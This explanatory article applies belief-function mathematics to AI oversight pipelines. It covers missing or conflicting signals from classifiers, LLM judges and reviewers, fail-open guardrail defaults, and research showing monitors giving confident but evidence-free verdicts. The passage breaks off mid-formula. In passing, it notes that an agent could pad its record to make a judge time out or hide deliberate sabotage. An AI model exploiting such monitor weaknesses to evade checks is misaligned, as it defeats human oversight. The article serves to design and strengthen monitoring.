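# Missing, Uncertain and Conflicting Signals in the Oversight of AI Systems

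## Oversight signals and the mathematics of partial belief

Overseeing AI systems means checking what they produce or do and stopping what is unacceptable. Each check yields an oversight signal, which is one source's report on whether an output or action is acceptable. The signal may be a score from a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories), the result of an automated test, or a verdict from a human reviewer or an LLM judge (a language model that assesses another model's work). Developers often run several checks in an oversight pipeline, which combines their signals to determine whether to release the output or action, block it or send it for review.

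An oversight pipeline has to produce a decision even when some signals never arrive, carry no information or contradict each other. The theory of belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, is a branch of mathematics for this kind of problem. Its main idea is to represent ignorance as a quantity separate from the evidence on either side of a question.

### One action and three checks

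An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, as well as answering in text. Suppose an agent managing a company's servers proposes to delete a directory of old backups. The deletion is safe if other copies exist and harmful if these are the only ones. Before the command runs, a classifier scores it, an LLM judge reads the record of the agent's work so far, and a human engineer looks at the request. Each of these three sources reports whether the action is safe or harmful.

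Some commercial coding agents already work roughly like this, though with fewer checks. In Claude Code, a classifier that Anthropic describes as a substitute for a human approver evaluates each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's Codex sends certain planned actions and their recent context to a second agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that this second agent can approve low-risk actions without interrupting the user, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

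Now suppose that the pipeline for the backup deletion stores one number per check, a harm score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. At least four different situations can lie behind the numbers:

- The check ran and found nothing. The classifier examined the command and returned a score close to 0.
- The check did not run. The engineer was off duty, or the call to the LLM judge timed out, and the software filled the empty field with a default value.
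- The check ran but was inconclusive. The judge read the whole record, found no mention of other copies, and returned 0.5.
- Two checks disagree. The classifier returned 0.05 and the judge 0.95, and the average is 0.5.

A stored 0 may mean that the result was clean, or that the check crashed and 0 was its default. A stored 0.5 may mean that a reviewer was missing, that a judge lacked the facts it needed, or that sources sharply disagreed. These cases call for different responses. A pipeline can retry a check that timed out, but rerunning an inconclusive judge on the same record is unlikely to help. A disagreement is a reason to find out which source is wrong. Even when a check runs properly, a low score is weak evidence of safety if it comes from a classifier that misses most destructive commands.

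Working systems draw some of these distinctions. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex reports a reviewer's timeouts separately from its denials and tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews of the same turn, interrupt the agent's work, but timeouts do not have this effect.

Inconclusive checks are harder to spot, because an LLM judge usually returns a verdict whether or not it has adequate grounds for one. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard LLM judge as a function that maps the item under evaluation and a fixed context to a verdict. Files, database records and the results of running code are often in neither input. In the backup case, if the record does not show whether other copies exist on the servers, a judge that sees only the record has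 to rely on its prior assumptions. The survey also covers judges that gather more evidence, for example by querying the system or rerunning a step. This makes some inconclusive checks informative, but it takes extra work.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Belief-function theory starts from a frame, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. For the deletion, the frame is {safe, harmful}. A mass function, written m, distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, whereas a probability distribution assigns weight only to single possibilities. Here, {safe}, {harmful} and the whole frame {safe, harmful} can receive weight. The empty set gets none, since one of the possibilities must be true. Weight on the whole frame is the uncommitted mass, which the evidence does not assign to either side.

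Two further quantities follow from the masses. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, gives the standard definitions for any set of possibilities A:

- Belief, Bel(A), is the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies entirely inside A. It is the mass that supports A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A. It is the mass that does not contradict A, and it equals 1 − Bel(not A).

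Suppose that the classifier's reading of the deletion command puts 0.7 on safe and 0.1 on harmful, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

| Set | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| {safe} | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| {harmful} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| {safe, harmful} | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Belief in safe is 0.7, the mass assigned to {safe} alone. Plausibility of safe is 0.9, because the uncommitted 0.2 is also compatible with safety. In ordinary probability, assigning 0.7 to safe would require assigning 0.3 to harmful. Here belief in harmful is only 0.1, and the uncommitted 0.2 is the gap between belief and plausibility for both possibilities.

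In a frame with only two possibilities, belief that favors neither can only be assigned to the whole frame. Larger frames also allow partial ignorance. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, by Gordon and Shortliffe, gives the example of a patient with jaundice and four candidate causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A test supports hepatitis or cirrhosis without favoring either, so the pair {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets 0.6 and the whole frame gets the remaining 0.4. Hepatitis alone then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, while the plausibility of gallstones drops to 0.4. An oversight pipeline could do the same with a frame of safe, harmful by accident and harmful by intent. A signal that detects destructive commands would support the last two as a pair, because it gives no evidence about the agent's motive.

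A mass function that puts all its weight on the whole frame is vacuous. For the deletion, it gives "safe" and "harmful" each a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Even odds instead put 0.5 on each and leave nothing uncommitted, so belief and plausibility both equal 0.5. Gordon and Shortliffe likewise argue that giving each possible cause of the patient's jaundice a probability of 0.25 before any tests would imply more information than the physician has. This doesn't settle whether a pipeline should treat a missing signal as vacuous, as even odds or as evidence of harm, and the choice can change the decision. Disagreement appears only when two mass functions are combined, and the combination rules handle it differently.

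The modern theory began with the statistician Arthur Dempster's 1967 paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. Dempster took a probability distribution over one set of outcomes and linked each outcome to several possible answers to another question, which gives each answer a lower and an upper probability. Glenn Shafer studied Dempster's papers as a doctoral student and renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief", as Shafer (2016) recounts in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*. The 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* detached the method from statistical inference and presented it as a general calculus for evidence. Related ideas date back to the seventeenth century, when Bishop George Hooper worked out how to combine the testimony of partly reliable witnesses. According to Shafer's *Foreword*, J. A. Barnett coined the name "Dempster-Shafer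 theory" in a 1981 article that brought belief functions into artificial intelligence.

Witnesses are also usually used to explain what a mass measures. In Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, the partially reliable witness is one of the theory's two main model cases. Suppose the engineer reports that the deletion is safe, and the report is reliable with probability 0.8. If the report is reliable, the deletion is safe, but if it is unreliable, it carries no information and the deletion may still be safe. The mass on safe is therefore 0.8, the uncommitted mass is 0.2, and the mass on harmful is 0 because the report contains no evidence of harm.

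In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) describes belief as a "probability of provability", meaning the chance that the available evidence is enough to establish a claim. Pearl doubts that decisions usually need this quantity. An engineer diagnosing a circuit wants the probability that a component is faulty, which can be much higher than the probability that the evidence proves it faulty. Shafer replies that the probability Pearl asks for sometimes does not exist, because nobody has the evidence to construct it. In oversight, a pipeline would ideally use the probability that the deletion destroys the only copy, but for an unusual action by a new model, there may be no record of comparable cases from which to estimate it.

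### The same probability from different amounts of evidence

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn applies this vocabulary to forecasts of AI catastrophe. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance, and illustrates the difference with a die.

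An observer has seen three of the die's six sides. One has a star and two are blank. Based on those three sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Across all six sides, the belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6, because two sides are known to be blank. The outcome is uncertain both because the roll is random and because the observer doesn't know what is on the three hidden sides.

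Lohn writes such a state as a triplet: the certainty that an event will occur, the certainty that it will not, and the ignorance that remains. For the die this is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). To recover a probability, Lohn drops the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which returns the 1/3. The same formula gives 0.25 for two very different experts:

| Triplet (for, against, ignorance) | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
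|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The expert with no ignorance has complete evidence, with one quarter pointing toward catastrophe and three quarters pointing away from it. The other expert has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule catastrophe out. A policymaker who hears "25 percent" from both cannot tell which expert has the evidence and which lacks it.

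The match between the two probabilities depends on Lohn's formula. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead gives 0.499 for the second triplet and leaves the first at 0.25. The formula also handles some triplets badly. It converts (0.25, 0, 0.75), which represents modest evidence for catastrophe and none against, to a probability of 1, and it gives no value for a vacuous triplet because that requires dividing zero by zero. The two experts hold different amounts of evidence under any conversion, but turning a mass function into a probability takes an extra assumption, which has to be explicit in any pipeline.

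Lohn also uses the triplets to reinterpret the results of an earlier study, in which a group of skeptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the skeptics had substantial evidence against it and the concerned group had hardly any. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and the groups' stated arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ. Lohn proposes also asking forecasters how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. One could ask a human reviewer or an LLM judge the same two questions about a proposed action.

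### Why belief and plausibility are not always bounds

For a single mass function, the classifier's 0.7 and 0.9 can be read as the lowest and highest values that the probability of safety can take. Assigning all of the uncommitted 0.2 to "harmful" leaves "safe" at 0.7, assigning it all to "safe" gives 0.9, and any other division gives a value in between. Lohn warns, however, that this reading can fail when the calculation includes conflicting evidence from several sources.

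Reading belief values as bounds on probability can fail even when sources don't conflict, as one of Lohn's examples shows. Two independent experts have triplets of (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). If these were bounds, the first expert would allow any probability of catastrophe from 0.15 to 1, and the second any from 0.2 to 1. The theory's standard combination rule multiplies the two ignorance values, 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and gives a combined belief of 0.32. As a lower bound, 0.32 would exclude 0.25, which both experts allow. It makes sense as a measure of accumulated support, because two independent reasons to expect something are stronger than one. Pearl objects more generally that no natural account connects the probabilities compatible with each source to those compatible with the combined result.

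Mass functions also cannot express some probability bounds. Pearl takes three mutually exclusive events, one of which must occur, and supposes only that none has a probability above 1/2. Each should then have belief 0 and plausibility 1/2. Because each event has belief 0, no mass is assigned to any event alone. Because each has plausibility 1/2, half of the mass lies outside it and must be assigned to the pair formed by the other two. The masses of the three pairs would then add up to 3/2, but the total can only be 1.

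Shafer chose the name "belief functions" to distinguish them from probability bounds, and has expressed disappointment that the debate continues. Smets (2000) attributes most of the confusion in the literature to treating several distinct models, including lower probabilities, as one because they share the name Dempster–Shafer theory. In a pipeline, a combined plausibility of harm of 0.05 does not mean that at most 5 percent of such actions are harmful. Anyone who wants that assurance needs a record of outcomes to check it against.

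Two other frameworks stay closer to ordinary probability. Bayesian updating starts from a prior probability of harm and multiplies the odds of harm by each signal's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the action is harmful divided by its probability if the action is safe. With a prior of 1 in 100, a warning that is ten times as probable for harmful actions as for safe ones raises the probability of harm to about 9 percent. A credal set represents an imprecise belief as a set of probability distributions, and the lowest and highest probabilities of harm in the set are bounds by construction. Shafer credits this approach to Peter Williams and Peter Walley, and regards it as a different theory from belief functions.

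## A missing or empty signal: zero trust, even odds or stated ignorance

In the earlier example, an agent proposes to delete a directory of old backups. The classifier assigns 0.7 to safe and 0.1 to harmful and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, but the LLM judge has timed out. A pipeline that combines both signals still needs an entry for the judge. It can count the missing verdict as evidence against the deletion, which is called zero trust (the term means something different in network security). It can also enter even odds, or enter a vacuous signal to record that the judge contributed nothing.

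The simplest pipelines average trust scores, where 1 means safe and 0 means harmful. If the classifier's score is 0.7 and the judge's is missing, the average is 0.35 when the missing score counts as 0, 0.6 when it counts as 0.5, and 0.7 when the pipeline leaves it out. A pipeline that releases actions scoring 0.65 or more would therefore allow the deletion only if it leaves out the missing score, even though the classifier's score is the same in all three cases.

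Mass functions can express all three entries. The table shows the results of combining the classifier's reading with the stand-in for the judge in two ways. Dempster's rule, the theory's standard rule for independent sources, multiplies the masses and rescales the result. The other method averages the masses. Each triplet gives the mass on safe, on harmful and on the whole frame.

| Entry for the missing verdict | Stand-in masses | After Dempster's rule | After averaging |
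|---|---|---|---|
| Zero trust (certainty of harm) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) |
| Even odds | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Stated ignorance | (0, 0, 1) | (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | (0.35, 0.05, 0.60) |

Under Dempster's rule, treating the timeout as certain evidence of harm cancels the classifier's evidence for safety, and would cancel any number of further clean checks. That is far more than a timeout warrants. A milder version of zero trust puts, say, 0.3 on harmful and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. The result is then about 0.62 on safe, 0.20 on harmful and 0.18 uncommitted, so other evidence still counts. However, only a record of what the judge's timeouts have meant in the past can justify the 0.3.

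Entering even odds for a missing check changes the combined reading, even though even odds look neutral. Belief in safe rises from 0.7 to 0.75, belief in harmful rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and the uncommitted mass vanishes. This makes it look as though losing a check added information. A second missing check entered the same way changes nothing, because no uncommitted mass remains. For the same reason, even odds are harmless in a calculation where every source already gives an ordinary probability.

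A vacuous entry leaves the classifier's reading unchanged under Dempster's rule but dilutes it in an average. Averaging in one missing check lowers belief in safe from 0.7 to 0.35, the same figure that a trust score of 0 produced, and averaging in two lowers it to 0.23. Belief in harmful also falls, so the result expresses doubt rather than suspicion, but a pipeline that uses only belief in safe cannot distinguish the two. Whether an entry is neutral depends on the combination rule, so a pipeline that averages masses has to leave missing sources out of the average and record their absence elsewhere.

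### How the list of possibilities changes even odds

Even odds also depend on how finely the pipeline divides the possibilities. With the frame {safe, harmful}, safe gets a probability of 1/2. If the developers split harm into accidental and intentional harm, equal shares give safe only 1/3, even though nobody has learned anything new about the deletion.

The change also affects the combined result. In the larger frame, the classifier's 0.1 goes to the pair {accident, intent}. Combining the classifier's reading with equal shares of 1/3 under Dempster's rule gives safe a belief of 0.6, down from 0.75 in the two-way frame. A release threshold of 0.7 would allow the deletion before the split and block it afterwards. The split does not affect a vacuous entry, because safe has belief 0 and plausibility 1 in either frame.

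A Bayesian can avoid the problem by dividing the probability unequally. Assigning 1/2 to safe and 1/4 to each kind of harm preserves the original odds. But the 1/2 then needs a basis other than the number of items on the list, such as the proportion of earlier deletions that turned out to be safe.

### Opinions and counts of evidence

Subjective logic, an extension of Dempster–Shafer theory, stores that starting proportion separately from the evidence. Its basic unit is an opinion with four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1, and for a two-way question they match the masses on safe, on harmful and on the whole frame. The base rate is the probability of safe in the absence of evidence. To turn an opinion into an ordinary probability, subjective logic assigns the uncertainty according to the base rate:

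P(safe) = b + a × u

With a base rate of 0.5, the classifier's reading gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. If 99 percent of comparable actions are safe, the base rate is 0.99 and the result is about 0.9. A missing verdict has the opinion (0, 0, 1), so the result is the base rate itself, while Lohn's formula for triplets is undefined in that case. Setting a base rate also makes explicit a choice that even odds leave implicit. Splitting harm into two kinds does not change the base rate unless someone decides to change it.

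Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, use such opinions to track how far a neural network's inputs and parameters rest on reliable evidence. One way they obtain opinions is from counts. If r observations support a claim and s observations oppose it, then

b = r / (W + r + s), d = s / (W + r + s), u = W / (W + r + s)

where W is a positive constant that sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. With W = 2, the classifier's reading corresponds to seven observations in favor of safety and one against. With no observations at all, u is 1 and the opinion is vacuous. One observation on each side gives u = 0.5, and 499 on each side give u = 0.002. All of these balanced opinions yield a probability of 0.5 when the base rate is 0.5, but they differ greatly in how much another observation would move them.

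The formula counts comparable observations, and a single LLM verdict does not supply them. Ten answers from the same judge all come from one model reading one record, so treating them as independent observations would understate the uncertainty. Subjective logic has separate fusion operators for sources that share evidence and for sources that do not.

### When a probability stands in for the amount of evidence

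Most classifiers and judges return only one number, so designers may be tempted to calculate the uncommitted mass from it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in UMAR, a system that predicts whether a company will have to restate its published accounts within two years. UMAR's structure resembles an oversight pipeline. One model analyzes management's discussion in the annual report, another 28 financial indicators, and a third the auditor's description of the most difficult matters in the audit. Each produces a probability p of a restatement, which the system converts into masses on high risk, on low risk and on the whole frame.

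UMAR sets the uncommitted mass to the normalized entropy of p, a measure of how hard an outcome with that probability is to predict:

u = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It divides the remaining 1 − u between high and low risk in proportion to p and 1 − p. The entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. Every probability of 0.5 therefore becomes a vacuous mass function, however much evidence supports it. The table compares the entropy with the uncertainty calculated from evidence counts (W = 2, base rate 0.5).

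| Observations for and against | Probability | u from counts | u from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 499 and 499 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 |

The error matters in UMAR's own setting, where restatements follow 8.2 percent of the company-years in the data. If a well-calibrated model gives a company a probability of 0.5, that company is about six times as likely as the average one to restate. UMAR discards this warning because it converts 0.5 to a vacuous mass, which has no effect under Dempster's rule. If a model has no specific information about a company and returns the average, 0.082, UMAR puts a mass of 0.54 on low risk, as if there were evidence that the accounts were sound. For an unsupported 0.99, UMAR would commit even more mass, leaving only 0.08 uncommitted.

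The final score adds half of the uncommitted mass to the mass on high risk. A single source that reports 0.082 therefore gets a score of about 0.25, so the conversion would distort even a correct probability. UMAR also flags a case for human review when the conflict between any two models, meaning the mass they jointly place on incompatible possibilities, exceeds 0.3. If one model reports 0.9 and another reports 0.1, the conflict is only 0.23. They would have to report about 0.92 and 0.08 to trigger a review.

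UMAR nevertheless performed well. Wang and colleagues used 3,200 company-years from US annual reports, of which 263 led to restatements. They trained the models on data from 2019–2021, calibrated them on 2022 and tested them on the 640 cases from 2023. UMAR's AUROC was 0.782, against 0.741 for the best of seven alternatives. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen restatement case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case. UMAR's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.052. Replacing Dempster's rule with simple averaging lowered the AUROC to 0.758 and raised the calibration error to 0.081.

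Agreement between the models was also informative. When all three indicated high risk, 52 percent of cases led to a restatement, compared with 25 percent when only the model of audit matters indicated high risk and 5 percent when all three indicated low risk.

These results support combining several sources, but they provide little evidence about the entropy formula. Wang and colleagues did not compare the formula with another way of setting the uncommitted mass, nor did they compare Dempster's rule with a Bayesian combination of the same three probabilities. The test also included no missing signals, because the sample kept only company-years with data from every source.

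### When silence is evidence

Stated ignorance also has a weakness. Under Dempster's rule, a vacuous entry for the judge has the same effect as leaving the judge out. This assumes that the judge's lack of a signal is unrelated to the danger, which can be badly wrong.

Suppose 1 percent of proposed actions are harmful, and the judge fails to answer on 2 percent of safe actions and 20 percent of harmful ones, perhaps because destructive commands tend to come at the end of long records that it can't process within its time limit. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,900 are safe, and 198 of those get no answer. The other 100 are harmful, and 20 of those get no answer. So 20 of the 218 unanswered actions, or 9.2 percent, are harmful.

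Ignoring the silence would leave the probability of harm at 1 percent. Even odds would also leave it there, since they favor neither side, and zero trust would raise it to 100 percent. The correct figure is 9.2 percent, because the two failure rates, 20 percent and 2 percent, give a likelihood ratio of 10. A mass function with 0.9 on harmful and 0.1 uncommitted gives the same result when combined with the 1 percent prior by Dempster's rule.

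A missing verdict is evidence about an action's danger only if the judge fails at different rates on harmful and safe actions, whatever its overall failure rate. If the judge failed on half of all actions regardless of their danger, a missing verdict would not change the odds that an action was harmful. If it failed less often on harmful actions than on safe ones, a missing verdict would be mildly reassuring. If an agent could make the judge time out, for example by padding the record, a missing verdict might be the strongest warning available.

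Statisticians have studied this problem since Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Data are "missing at random" if, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. In the backup case, this condition allows the judge to time out more often on actions that the classifier scores poorly, because the pipeline has that score. But among actions with the same score, timeouts must be equally common for safe and harmful ones.

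De Cooman and Zaffalon show in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* that the conclusion to draw from a missing result depends heavily on what one assumes about why it is missing. For example, a patient has a 1 percent chance of having a disease, and the result of a perfectly accurate test is missing. If only positive results go missing, the patient certainly has the disease, and if only negative ones do, the patient certainly does not. Someone who knows nothing about why results go missing can therefore say only that the probability lies between 0 and 1, not that it is still 1 percent.

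A vacuous mass for the judge expresses ignorance of what the judge would have concluded, and the classifier's evidence still counts. Ignorance of why the judge is silent is much deeper, and can override all the other evidence, including the prior. A pipeline that enters a vacuous mass has already assumed something about why the judge is silent.

De Cooman and Zaffalon propose a conservative updating rule for missing inputs to a classifier. The rule calculates the probability for each value the missing input could have had and reports the whole range. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90 percent of safe actions and 90 percent of harmful ones, and the prior probability of harm is 1 percent. A verdict of "safe" would lower that probability to 0.1 percent, and a verdict of "harmful" would raise it to 8.3 percent. If the verdict is missing, the rule reports a range from 0.1 to 8.3 percent.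 These limits hold only if the chance of losing a verdict depends only on what the verdict would have been. The 9.2 percent in the earlier example is higher because there the judge's failures depend directly on whether the action is harmful.

*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) develops the idea further by filling in all possible values only for data that an unknown process has made incomplete. A pipeline could then treat a known network outage as harmless, while an unexplained missing signal would widen the range.

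A missing verdict is the extreme case of coarse data, which narrow the answer to a set of possibilities without identifying one. Conditioning on such a set means ruling out everything outside it and rescaling the remaining probabilities. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern explain that this is valid exactly when the observation is equally probable under every possibility it leaves open, a condition known as "coarsening at random".

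Ruling out one option and rescaling the probabilities of the rest can give the wrong answer, as the Monty Hall puzzle shows. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, opens door 3. Ruling out door 3 and rescaling gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But the host has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and can open either door 2 or door 3 if the car is behind door 1. If the host chooses between them at random, door 3 is twice as likely to be opened when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3.

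The same test applies to a judge that reports "harmful, but the motive is unclear". The pipeline can treat this report as neutral between accident and intent only if the judge gives it equally often in both cases. An agent that hides deliberate sabotage well would break this condition. Grünwald and Halpern find that coarsening at random does not often hold, and that in some realistic settings no assignment of probabilities can satisfy it. They propose modelling the procedure that generates the observations, though its probabilities are often unknown. Shafer argued in 1985 that correct updating requires knowing this procedure, but noted that in practice it is not always known.

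For LLM judges, the causes of missing verdicts vary:

- In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), software could not extract a verdict from about 24 percent of one judge's answers, against almost none of another's. The cause was a bug in generating the text, and the failures did not cluster in any identifiable group of prompts. Enforcing a fixed output format raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8 percent. Here the assumption that absence is uninformative looks reasonable.
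- *JudgeSense* (2026) separates malformed answers from refusals, which the model's provider flags as declined. A change of wording that preserves the meaning can determine whether a judge answers at all. Dropping the refusals would then compare judges on different items, so the benchmark also reports results for items that all the judges answered, and a figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

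A missing signal is more worrying for oversight when a refusal causes it. Providers' content filters respond to what a text contains, so a judge may well be more likely to produce no signal on the dangerous cases the pipeline is meant to catch.

Developers who don't know why verdicts are missing can still measure how much the missing verdicts affect their results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) analyzes 52,500 judgments from seven models, of which 94.2 percent contained a readable verdict. The smallest model produced unreadable output in 23 percent of its ratings. Counting the unreadable ratings as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed a model's error rate by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven. Because a pipeline is used to decide individual cases, missing verdicts can still lead to serious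 errors even when they barely change the average.

### Verdicts without evidence

A signal can also be empty even when the check ran and returned an answer. Some evaluations save computation by reading a judge's verdict from the first token, or unit of text, that it would produce. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) reports that this token is not a verdict for up to 49 percent of the answer pairs compared. Changing two characters in the requested answer format moved the share of valid first tokens by 17 percentage points. A pipeline that always converts the first token into a score would produce what looks like evidence even when the token contains no verdict.

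The harder case is a well-formed verdict on a question that the judge cannot settle from its input. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) builds such cases from a service that several customers share. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The reply is a leak if the detail belongs to another customer. Xu draws two interchangeable values at random and tosses a coin to decide which one is the user's own, so a monitor that sees only the request and the reply cannot tell a leak from a correct answer.

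This follows from a general limit. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks that a monitor blocks and the share of clean replies that it approves. For any monitor that sees a single record, however capable, it can be at most

1/2 + 1/2 × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the records of leaks and of clean replies differ statistically. It is 0 if both kinds of record have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In the coin-toss cases TV is 0, so the limit is 50 percent. All nine LLM monitors that Xu tested performed at about that level, which is the best possible result.

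Abstaining would be the fitting response, but when Xu gave the monitors a "cannot verify" option, they used it only 12.6 percent of the time on average, and no model exceeded 24 percent. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98 percent of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of the clean replies. Newer models may abstain more often, but greater capability cannot raise the 50 percent limit.

The two models' verdicts look like strong evidence for opposite conclusions, but neither is evidence for anything. A pipeline should therefore enter a vacuous signal for this type of question, whatever the judge answers. It has to recognize the type of question from the input, because the verdict doesn't reveal it. Measured likelihood ratios would also expose the problem. A monitor that approves leaks and clean replies equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its approval doesn't change the probability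 of a leak.

Xu also tested highly visible leaks, in which the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every one of these leaks, but the monitors averaged only 60.9 percent. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent for the seven models tested with and without it. The same sentence made no difference in the coin-toss cases. Poor instructions and missing information can produce similar scores, but a better prompt helps only when the instructions are the problem.

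A monitor that lacks information needs another observation to get it. Xu re-ran each request with the other customer's data changed, since a reply that changes along with that data must depend on it. The monitors scored 90.0 percent with the second run and a rule for comparing the two runs, and 65.8 percent with the second run but no rule. When they only imagined the second run, they stayed at 50.4 percent. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2 percent of the time, while random guessing would have matched it 25 percent of the time. The models did worse than chance mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen.

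The remedy is limited when a reply can leak data through a passing remark. A monitor that compares only the requested field detects 1.4 percent of such leaks. One that compares everything in the reply detects 90.4 percent but also flags 75.7 percent of clean replies, because a model words its answers differently from run to run.

LLM judges were no better at recognizing whether a question could be settled. Two of them certified all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of the test as undecidable. A simple statistical check then showed that the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a clue that monitors could exploit. Correcting this invalidated three of Xu's findings. Xu concludes that claims of undecidability need a proof, which random assignment provides, and that agreement between judges cannot replace it.

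Some evaluations let the judge abstain. The harm judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) can finish its work and return "Unverifiable" if it never observed the evidence that its own criteria require. The evaluation distinguishes this outcome from a run that stops early, for example after reaching its step limit or repeating the same read-only call five times.

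### What guardrail software does when a check fails

Guardrails are software checks on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail fails open if the system continues when the check cannot run, and fails closed if the system stops. Whether to continue is a separate choice from how to record the missing evidence, so a pipeline can record a missing check as vacuous and still block the action. In practice, the software often combines the record and the decision.

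The clearest example is OpenAI's Guardrails library. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* in November 2025, a check that fails to run returns, by default, the same value as a check that found no violation, and the application continues. A strict mode raises an error instead. Mend's *Error handling* describes the same permissive default for a similar product, but that product's result also includes a separate field marking the failure, so an application can tell a failed check from one that found no violation if its developers have it check that field.

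The version of the Azure content filter that Microsoft documented in November 2025 likewise let requests complete unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow. The response then carried an error message in place of the filter's result. By contrast, the guardrail in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* blocks requests by default when its server is unreachable.

Defaults can differ even within one product. When a guardrail from Fiddler gives the caller no verdict, it blocks the request if the network connection to the checking service failed, but lets it through if the service was reachable and an internal check timed out.

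AISIX, a gateway that relays traffic between applications and AI models, changed its default from failing open to failing closed in version 0.11.0, according to its documentation page *Guardrail Behavior*. Operators can still choose to fail open, and the gateway then records a reason for each request that bypassed a check. However, files that users upload or download pass through unchecked, and the usage record does not show this, so an empty reason field does not prove that the gateway screened everything.

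Claude Code treats actions and reports differently when its server-side classifier gives no verdict. The software denies an unreviewed action, and ten responses in a row without a verdict can end the agent's turn. If the classifier is unavailable to review the finished work of a subagent, a helper to which the main agent has delegated a task, the software still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The report can be checked later, whereas an action such as a deletion may be impossible to undo. Whether a particular check should fail open or closed depends on how much harm a wrong release or a wrong block would do.

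## Dempster's rule and its paradoxes

A vacuous entry represents a check that returned no result. When the classifier and the LLM judge both return results but disagree, the pipeline must combine two informative mass functions into one. Suppose the classifier again assigns 0.7 to the backup deletion being safe and 0.1 to its being harmful, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The judge assigns 0.2 to safe and 0.6 to harmful, and also leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

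### Multiplying, intersecting and rescaling

Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other. It assigns each product to the intersection of the two masses' sets, meaning the possibilities that both sets contain.

| | Judge: safe, 0.2 | Judge: harmful, 0.6 | Judge: uncommitted, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: safe, 0.7 | 0.14 to safe | 0.42 to the empty set | 0.14 to safe |
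| Classifier: harmful, 0.1 | 0.02 to the empty set | 0.06 to harmful | 0.02 to harmful |
| Classifier: uncommitted, 0.2 | 0.04 to safe | 0.12 to harmful | 0.04 uncommitted |

Safe and harmful have no possibility in common, so two of the nine products go to the empty set. Their sum, 0.44, is the conflict K. A mass function puts nothing on the empty set, so the rule discards K and divides the other totals by 1 − K, which is 0.56. The 0.32 on safe becomes 0.57, the 0.20 on harmful becomes 0.36, and the uncommitted 0.04 becomes 0.07. In general, for any nonempty set A,

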